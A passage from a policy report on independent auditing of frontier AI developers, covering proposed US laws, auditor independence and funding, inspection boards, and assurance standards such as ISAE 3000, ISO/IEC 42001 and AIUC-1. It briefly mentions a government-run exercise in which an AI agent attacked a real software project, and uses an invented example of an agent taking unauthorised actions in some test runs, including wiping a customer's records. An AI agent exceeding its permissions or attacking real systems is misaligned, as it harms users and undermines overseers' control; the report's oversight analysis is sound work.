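Stan points out that the deadlines also don't set a date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The accord does not say what qualifications the auditor needs. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, calls this omission a giant loophole.

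The accord still matters because it starts a year before the Illinois audits. The six companies could use 2027 to find out which records an auditor needs and which of their promises nobody can check. The reports from those trial audits go to the companies' boards, so it is up to the companies whether outsiders learn anything from them.

### Bills before Congress

The US Congress had not passed any law on frontier audits by early December 2026. One of the leading proposals is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The July text lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as its sponsor, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since proposed a revised version.

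Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared that version with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The other two proposals have further requirements:

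- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

The Great American AI Act is also still a draft and imposes no duties on anyone.

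Test results would probably have their most direct effect under the MONITOR Act, because the regulator would have to decide what evidence is good enough to approve a release. It would have to judge cases like the model that scored 18% against a limit of 20%, and could not let the developer set that limit in its own framework. Evaluators working inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could see how staff produced a score and what managers did with it, which they could not fully learn from documents alone.

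None of the three bills that Transformer compared would override stronger state laws, so a developer that received federal approval for a model under the MONITOR Act could still need an audit under Illinois law.

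## Who should conduct the audits, and who checks the auditors?

Each of the six signatories to the White House accord has promised to hire an outside auditor, but the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as one. Desai argues that two developers could therefore both keep this promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of AI and would benefit if companies had to buy them. Even so, the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest.

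Other proposals name a type of auditor but disagree on which. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes plans for private verification organisations, a single independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

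### Six candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own audit team | Knows the system best | Almost complete | Weakest | Large | Managers and the board |
| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on frontier models | By agreement | No profit motive, but donors and personal ties matter | Small | Its own board and donors |
| Specialist firm | Strong in its field, such as cybersecurity | By contract | AI companies may be clients | Growing | Owners and clients |
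| Accounting or certification firm | Strong on records and controls, weaker on models | By contract | Long-standing rules, but clients pay | Large | Professional bodies and courts |
| Government institute | Strong on national security | Mostly voluntary in the US and UK, with legal powers in the EU | No client, but exposed to politics | Limited by pay and recruitment | Ministers and legislators |
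| Researcher without a contract | Varies | The public product | No tie to the developer | Many people with little money | Readers and other researchers |

A developer's own team can watch a model throughout training and report problems while there is still time to fix them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments complement this work but do not replace it. It considers them most useful when a model is close to a dangerous threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. The Forum represents developers, but few of the developers' critics would want them to stop testing their own models.

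The European think tank interface points out that testers of general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, which gives a biased tester many ways to influence the result. It cites Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as warnings against relying on internal testing. Boeing is the best example, because US regulators had let its employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Enron and Wirecard are better evidence that outside auditors can fail too, since theirs approved the companies' accounts for years.

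Non-profit evaluators have experience with frontier models and don't need to make a profit from audits. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. The pseudonymous critic SE Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A binding contract or a law could prevent Anthropic from revoking that authority, but it wouldn't solve the staff shortage.

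Specialist firms can hire faster. Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, is to red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture also knows how large organisations use AI. But Accenture earns money by helping those organisations adopt AI, so it may gain when they trust the models.

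Accountants know how to test records, document their work and refuse to sign an opinion. *AI assessments*, from the accountancy body ACCA, describes them as already equipped to evaluate systems and interpret data. This claim is partly promotional, since ACCA's members would get the work. An accountant could establish that a committee approved a release two days before a safety test ended, but might not notice that the testers had used poor prompts. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

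Government institutes have no client to lose, and they have knowledge that private firms lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. But they are still subject to politics, and a new government can change what they test. They can also make serious mistakes, as the AI Security Institute did when an agent in one of its exercises attacked a real software project.

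Researchers who have no contract with a developer can study questions that no developer would pay for, and publish the answers without permission. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts have called for legal protections for such work. Without those protections, a company could close a researcher's account or threaten to sue over a test that broke its terms of use. Because these researchers can use only the public product, their work is more a check on audits than a substitute for them.

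### Public or private auditors?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide which work governments should do themselves. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals, because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to verify. They concluded that private firms under public oversight could do governance audits, security audits and black-box tests more efficiently.

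Brundage and colleagues want governments mainly to supervise. They would give private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, a larger role, including the deepest technical work.

The disagreement is mostly about whether governments can hire the people they need. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff, as regulators of nuclear safety and medicines do. If governments can't recruit them, private auditors will have to do more of the sensitive work. But even a small government institute could run the tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons or real cyberattacks, and leave interviews and reviews of records to a private firm. A government institute that tests by invitation also depends on the developer's willingness, and may see less than a private auditor with a legal right to documents.

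### How an audited company can influence its auditor

#### It pays

Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them more likely to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

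Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, states that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The companies themselves gave it nothing, and by November 2026 it had not carried out any paid evaluations. This disclosure is unusually candid, but the percentages count only donors who worked for a developer when they donated. They exclude former employees, even those who still held many shares. Readers also cannot tell how much a figure of 32% should reduce their confidence in a report.

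METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses significant free model access from the companies it assesses, and would have to raise more money if they withdrew it.

Pooled funding would separate the auditor's income from any one client. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the auditors. The best evidence for this idea comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully,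 and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that central payment would work alone. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by taking another, but checking a conclusion about a frontier model could take months. If six companies supplied nearly all of the fund, they could still pressure whoever managed it.

#### It sets the scope

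A developer could ask an auditor to examine only its chat product and leave out the agents that its researchers use. The report might be accurate, but Desai warns that customers could mistake narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

Standard terms written by a regulator would make it harder to exclude an embarrassing subject from an audit, but if they omit something important, they omit it for every company. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, considers the scope of New York City's law on hiring software too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. A developer may object that this allows an open-ended search, so the contract should state who settles disputes over scope.

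#### It chooses the auditor

A company that can interview several auditors can hire the one likely to be most lenient. It may not have to ask for leniency, because auditors who want the work can see which competitors get hired. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from choosing auditors this way.

Having a regulator assign auditors would be a stronger remedy, but so few auditors are qualified that the regulator might have to choose between one with a conflict of interest and one without the right skills. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over the firm. Still, an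 auditor with such an investor could have a reason to judge the developer harshly, and the developer could reasonably worry about its secrets leaking.

Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models would give every reviewer this conflict of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think such reviews are unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

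Fixed terms are another option. If a company can't dismiss its auditor for five years, the auditor can be critical without risking its job, at least until the contract is due for renewal. But five years is long enough for the auditor to become friendly with the staff. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company. A shorter limit would give auditors less time to form friendships, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the developer works.

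#### It controls publication

When METR worked with early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, and that nobody should describe it as an audit. The terms have since improved. Anthropic has promised not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. In the heavily redacted November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

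Critics doubt that Anthropic's approach is enough. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether it will create meaningful oversight. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her point applies most clearly to trade secrets, because almost any detail of how a company trains its models could help a competitor.

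A regulator who received the full report could check whether the redactions were fair. This would protect the public only if the regulator had the expertise to understand the report and the power to order publication. It would also create another copy that spies or hackers could steal.

Even when an auditor has the right to publish everything, the developer keeps some influence, because an auditor that needs to be invited back may soften its report. Bak-Coleman argues that current independence rules cannot address this. Some organisations are less dependent on developers. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence. But an auditor can't do its job without access, so a legal right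 to that access would help more than any contract.

#### It hires the evaluators

AI companies pay well and need people with the skills of a good auditor. Bak-Coleman found that METR's disclosures for the Anthropic assessment showed an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The answer to the standard question about working for both organisations at the same time was still "No", because the evaluator had not yet been hired.

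The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that includes a question about employment. Bak-Coleman complains that the question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. His evidence shows a gap in the form, not that anyone changed a finding to get a job, but readers can't judge that risk unless the form covers these ties.

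Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. The usual objection is that these would shrink an already small pool of auditors. Someone who has just left a frontier developer knows where its records are and which tests its staff distrust, and a two-year ban would waste much of that knowledge. A narrower rule could let former employees advise the audit team but not decide on findings about their old employer. American heart associations already have a similar rule for medical guidelines, which lets experts with relevant commercial ties join the discussion but not vote.

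Cooling-off periods don't cover friendship or marriage. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to recuse itself. Developers and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do.

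Placing evaluators inside the company could strengthen these ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go for drinks with the staff until "the staffers become almost your friends". But Chiodo also considers access to people more important than access to documents, so keeping auditors out of the building would have a drawback too. Rotating the auditors regularly and having a second team outside the company review their findings would be a reasonable compromise.

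### When evaluators audit their own tests

Suppose a developer hires a firm to design a test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon. A year later, the same firm audits the developer's claim that the model is below the threshold. If the test measures the wrong skill, the firm would have to criticise its own work, and might have to tell other clients that their results are unreliable too. It may also miss the flaw, since its staff would bring the same assumptions to the audit as to the design.

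An outside organisation could easily end up checking results from a test it designed, because the Frontier Model Forum lists both designing specialised assessments and confirming developers' results among the jobs that outsiders can do. The same problem can arise with policies. METR developed an early approach in which companies increase their safeguards as a model's measured capabilities rise, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. METR could probably judge fairly whether a company had followed such a policy, but it would be less well placed to judge whether this kind of policy works.

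The simplest remedy is to forbid a firm from auditing any test or control that it helped create. Financial auditors have followed similar rules since the Enron scandal, and the Digital Services Act bars auditors from providing related non-audit services to the same company for a year before and after the audit. In frontier AI, however, the designer of a test may be one of the few people who understand it. A workable alternative is for the designers to run and explain the test, while a separate organisation reviews its validity and signs the conclusion. Dividing these roles between two teams in one firm would be weaker, because both teams would share an employer whose reputation depends on the test.

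### Are there enough auditors?

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The wider AI assurance market is much larger. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 companies in the British market, with a total gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024, or a little under £2 million per company. But these figures cover all kinds of AI assurance, and a firm that checks hiring software for bias may have nobody who can search for a hidden ability in a frontier model.

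A good team also needs a wide range of skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, says he would form "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety non-profits and universities. This would make better use of the available experts but wouldn't create more of them, and the companies under audit can still offer them higher pay.

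Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together, that is at least $400 million a year if spread evenly, which should attract many new people to the field. But Anthropic would then have helped pay for a large share of the capacity that its competitors might need. OpenAI or Google could object to being audited by people whose work Anthropic had helped fund, and everyone else could object if those people audited Anthropic.

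Deadlines could make the shortage worse. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage warns of auditors producing many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. The first year of mandatory audits in Illinois should involve only a handful of developers, which gives the field some time. Continuous audits at AAL-3 would be far more demanding because each company would need a permanent team.

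### Who checks the auditors?

Brundage proposes a board that would audit the auditors. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that studies how to make independent audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It runs pilot projects but does not intend to sell audits. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years.

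AVERI's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It gets most of its money from fees on public companies and brokers, so the firms it inspects don't choose how much to pay it. Brundage wants an AI version that could offer better salaries than a government agency but would remain democratically accountable. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

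The accounting board's record shows that inspection is useful but doesn't guarantee good audits. About 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections had at least one deficiency serious enough that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. By then, the board had been inspecting firms for two decades, against standards much more settled than any in AI.

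Inspection could change an auditor's incentives. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, honesty would cost the auditor an expected $1.5 million. If inspectors caught 10% of unjustified favourable reports, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million to outweigh that loss. If they caught half, a penalty above $3 million would be enough. If a regulator assigned the auditor instead, the auditor would have no contract to lose by being honest.

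Fines would have less effect on a non-profit that audits in exchange for access rather than fees. A public inspection report or the loss of a licence would probably matter more to it.

A licence would require auditors to meet minimum standards of competence and independence before they could start work. California's proposed registry would require less. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for turning it into a profession. A profession can expel members who break its rules, but established firms can also use its entry requirements to keep out competitors. Requirements that favoured long experience of certification could exclude a small group of researchers who know how to find a dangerous ability and admit a large firm that doesn't.

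The people who write the rules have interests too. AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard" that needs a more demanding successor. No donor provides most of AVERI's funding, but its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. AVERI publishes all of this, but a body that could license auditors would need funding that neither auditors nor developers could withdraw.

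Such a board would also have to decide how strict to be at the start. Demanding complete separation from AI companies in 2027 might exclude almost everyone with the technical skill to do the work, but a licence granted to everyone would be worthless. The board could issue temporary licences for particular tasks, such as testing cybersecurity or reviewing governance records, and inspect every early audit. Inspecting them all would be possible in the first years because there would be so few developers to cover, and the inspections would show which conflicts of interest had affected the findings.

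## To what standard should the audits be done?

A board that inspects auditors has to compare their work with written standards. In this field, a "standard" can specify how to run a test, what result is acceptable, how to conduct an audit, or who is qualified to conduct one. Drinking water has all four kinds. Laboratories follow a set method for measuring lead, the World Health Organization's guideline limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre, inspectors follow rules when they check a water company's records, and laboratories need accreditation. Language models have draft test methods, very few limits on acceptable results, general rules for auditing, and accreditation rules that deal mainly with how companies are managed.

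### How to run a test

The main US guidance is voluntary and still a draft. In January 2026, NIST published the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

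In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, added advice for third-party evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper advises them to score every model's answers by the same rules, but to consider different prompts for different models if they want to know the most that each can do. It also advises them to record each change to a prompt and its effect on the score, because testers who keep adjusting a prompt may fit it to the particular questions in the test. Finally, it recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

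This guidance leaves out much of what an auditor of a frontier developer needs. It doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous work, or the interpretation of results. It refers evaluators to other documents for most of the special problems of testing agents. The network also considers it an open question whether running a cheaper version of a test, with less computing power, is good practice, which would matter to an auditor on a fixed fee.

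NIST covers part of the interpretation in a separate statistical report, NIST AI 800-3, which analyses the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's score on a particular set of questions from its expected score on all questions of that kind. If a model always gets the same 160 of 200 questions right, its score on that benchmark is exactly 80%. But if those questions are a random sample from a larger set, its success rate across the larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 85%. NIST's method estimates each question's difficulty as well as the model's accuracy, and often gives a more precise interval than simpler methods. An auditor has to know which of the two scores the developer's claim is about.

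Another NIST draft would give companies more freedom. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using generic tests. The comment period closed on October 6. A custom test may suit a product better, but a company that designs its own can also choose tasks it expects the product to do well on.

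The EU's code of practice has more legal weight, at least for the companies that signed it. Their evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). Evaluators still need a method for reaching these goals.

### What result is acceptable

Very few rules set a score that a frontier model must reach or stay below. Developers set thresholds in their own frameworks, the state laws let them do so, and the US government keeps its criteria for vetting models confidential.

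Under American employment guidelines dating from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Hiring software with an impact ratio of 0.75 would therefore raise a concern under the guidelines, even though New York City's audit law sets no pass mark. The four-fifths threshold has lasted partly because it applies to real decisions about people, which don't become easier over time as benchmark questions do.

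A frontier standard could likewise limit the probability of real harm, but nobody can yet measure the probability of a rare catastrophe well enough to enforce such a limit. A limit on a benchmark score would be easy to enforce but could become meaningless within a year or two.

### How to conduct an audit

Accountants already have a general standard for checking claims that aren't about past finances. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, can apply to subjects as different as carbon emissions and computer security. It binds practitioners who state that they follow it, though it isn't a law, and many professional bodies require their members to use it or a national equivalent. It allows the auditor to measure the subject directly or to check someone else's measurement, the two approaches that Lam and colleagues described.

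An auditor working under ISAE 3000 must first establish that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The model is safe" would fail this test, and the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on it. "The agent exceeds its permissions in less than 2% of runs under these conditions" could pass, although ISAE 3000 doesn't set the 2% threshold or provide a method for testing an agent.

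The standard has two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives the opinion, with high confidence but not certainty, that the claim is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. The AI Assurance Levels are a similar scheme with four grades, but they are a proposal, whereas auditors have used these two levels for years.

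An error or omission is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's readers. Rounding a cheating rate from 0.84% to 0.8% would rarely be material, but leaving out that one of the runs wiped a customer's records could be, even though the rate would be the same. Materiality depends on what readers need, so it doesn't change with the level of assurance.

Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb for materiality, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and then adjust it. AI auditors have no equivalent, and the readers of their reports may have very different needs. A bank buying an agent cares about deleted records, while a state official may care only about deaths and catastrophic losses. The auditor should name the intended readers before deciding what is material. Illinois could have avoided some uncertainty by defining "material deviation" in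 terms of the intended readers.

ISAE 3000 may eventually prove too general for AI. The IAASB has already written a separate standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, which FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* describes as the replacement for ISAE 3000 in that field. AI assurance could develop in the same way, with auditors using a general standard until they have enough experience to write a specialised one.

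### Two conclusions from the same evidence

In this invented example, a company states that version 4.2 of its customer-service agent takes unauthorised actions in less than 2% of runs under its test conditions. The company ran the agent 1,000 times, and its scoring program found unauthorised actions in 8 runs. If the runs are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 1.6%, which is entirely below 2%.

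An auditor giving limited assurance might write:

> We interviewed the testers, recalculated the score and read 30 transcripts. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement about version 4.2 is materially wrong. We did less work than we would need for a positive opinion.

An auditor giving reasonable assurance might write:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that version 4.2 takes unauthorised actions in less than 2% of runs under its test conditions is correct in all material respects. We give no opinion on other versions or conditions, or on whether 2% is low enough.

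The company's results are the same in both cases. The second auditor has done much more to check them:

| Question | Work for limited assurance | Work for reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company report every run? | Ask the testers and check that the totals agree | Compare the list of runs with computing logs and bills |
| Did it test the version on sale? | Read the version number in the test report | Compare the hash of the tested model with that of the product, and compare their settings |
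| Did the program score the runs correctly? | Read 30 transcripts | Read all 8 flagged runs and more than half of the others |
| Do the tasks match the claim? | Discuss them with the testers | Have an independent expert review them, and add new tasks |
| Could staff have changed the results? | Ask how the company stores them | Test whether the controls on the records work |

The number of runs an auditor should read depends on how many misses would be material. If the program missed unauthorised actions in four of the 992 runs it marked as clean, the true count would be 12 and the upper end of the confidence interval would reach 2.1%. The evidence would then no longer support the company's claim, so four misses are material. An auditor who reads 30 of the 992 runs at random has an 88% chance of seeing none of the four, and must read about 523 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

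ISAE 3000 doesn't require 95%, and another auditor might choose a different figure. A second scoring program could reduce the number of transcripts the auditor has to read, but only if the auditor had evidence that the two programs don't tend to miss the same actions. If the result had been 2 runs in 1,000 instead of 8, it would have taken more misses to change the conclusion, and the auditor could have read fewer.

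Neither conclusion would be justified if the auditor had found a serious fault. An auditor who learned during the interviews that the company had discarded 200 bad runs would have to investigate further, even in an assignment for limited assurance. If the company did not correct the error, the auditor would have to report it.

### Who is qualified to audit?

The most detailed accreditation rules cover the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for these certification bodies, and national accreditation bodies can use it to decide which of them are competent.

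Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The auditor must also have spent at least ten days on audits or taken part in three audits of management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's kind of AI. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can substitute experience of three information-security audits for three AI audits. These are sensible minimums for reviewing procedures, but an auditor could meet them without ever trying to elicit a dangerous ability from a language model.

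The independence rules bar a certification body from advising its clients on managing AI or carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. It must also ask before the audit whether the client will withhold any confidential records. If the auditors can't do the work properly without them, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. A frontier auditor would benefit from the same rule, because a developer could no longer refuse access to essential records and still receive a favourable report.

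### What a management certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical Indian edition, requires the organisation to assess risks, assign responsibilities, monitor results and correct failures. But the organisation sets its own objectives, and the standard contains no minimum score for a model.

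Suppose two companies sell assistants that answer patients' questions about medicines. One aims for 99% of doses to be correct and the other for 85%. Both measure their results every month, investigate mistakes and report them to a senior manager. An auditor might question whether the second company's risk assessment justifies its target, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and both companies could be certified. ISO requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, so neither company may use it to label its assistant as certified.

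A good score is equally poor evidence of good management. A third company's assistant might give the correct dose 99.5% of the time in a test that one engineer ran before launch. But if nobody recorded the model version, reads complaints or knows how to repeat the test, the company may not notice when its provider replaces the model. Patients would then be relying on a system that nobody has tested, even though the original score was accurate.

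A buyer needs both kinds of evidence and a way to connect them. The auditor could follow one bad test result through the company's records to see who received it, what they decided and whether a later test showed that the repair worked. ISO/IEC 42006 comes close to this by requiring audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the responsible part of the management system.

### Joining SOC 2 to tests of agents

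A new American package tries to combine the two. In October 2026 the AICPA, which represents certified public accountants in the United States, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

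The accountants' part is a SOC 2 examination, in which a licensed accountant assesses a service company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer files. The accountant judges these controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Accountants must follow professional standards when they issue SOC 2 reports, but companies usually buy the reports because customers ask for them.

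The other part is AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls for AI agents, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman, Desai's firm, says the testing uses thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. AIUC runs the technical tests, and an accredited auditor examines the company's policies and other evidence. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

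The package addresses a weakness in management certificates because the agent itself is tested and retested. Desai calls it a promising step, but as the first firm AIUC accredited, Schellman stands to gain from the scheme's success.

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser is more cautious. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The customer chooses the auditor and has considerable freedom to decide what the certificate covers, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". In some areas that call for judgement, documents alone can satisfy a requirement.

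AIUC's founders reply that lenient certificates would cost them money, because they insure the certified agents. This is a fair point about losses that the policies cover and that AIUC hasn't passed on to other insurers. But AIUC has less reason to worry about harm that nobody claims for, such as poor advice that an agent gives to thousands of customers without anyone noticing.

The criteria for SOC 2 are also changing. The AICPA is accepting comments on new Trust Services Criteria until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects them to deal with emerging technologies such as AI. A second proposal, reported in November, concerns how a company describes the system under examination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For an agent, a useful description would include the model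 version, the tools it can use and the data it can reach. Buyers should check whether the accountant's opinion covers AIUC's test results or only the company's general controls.

### Should standards wait for better science?

People who want to wait worry that early rules will lock in weak tests. For example, the European Union used to measure cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a fixed laboratory driving cycle, and manufacturers learned to design cars that did well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. The EU began to introduce a new test in 2017. A fixed benchmark for language models could go out of date much faster, since developers can train on similar questions and a model may recognise the test.

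A company that has passed an official test has less reason to look for dangers that the test misses. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise or lag behind changes in the industry. Detailed rules could also exclude small developers. Desai wants audits to remain affordable for them, with requirements that match the risks.

Those who want standards now reply that vague rules are no more neutral than specific ones. Without fixed requirements, a company can choose a favourable test, a narrow scope and a lenient auditor, then truthfully report that it passed. Zeltser sees this danger in SOC 2, where audit firms compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the whole system's credibility. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but it does not name any. If nobody writes suitable ones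 before then, the first few auditors' habits could become the accepted standard.

Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify which kind of standard they mean. Fixing a benchmark or a pass mark in 2026 would be risky because both could soon be useless, so there is a good argument for waiting. That argument is weak against rules for evidence and independence. Requiring an auditor to obtain a list of every run, for example, is much safer because the list will matter whatever the test is.

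### What to fix and what to leave open

Brundage and colleagues would combine the auditor's freedom over methods and scope with a standard process, in which companies have a formal chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusion. Combined with the guidance on testing, this suggests a short list of minimum procedures for any audit that relies on evaluation results:

- Write down the claim, the intended readers and the decision rule before seeing the results.
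- Record the model version, settings and elicitation, and account for every run.
- Have people check a random sample of the automatic scores.
- State the level of assurance, what the audit left out, and who chose its scope.

If auditors can choose the tasks, prompts and tools to suit each model, a lenient auditor can avoid the hardest tests. One remedy is the "comply or explain" rule that British companies follow on corporate governance. An auditor would use the recommended method or publish a reason for using another, and inspectors could check whether the reasons consistently favoured the client.

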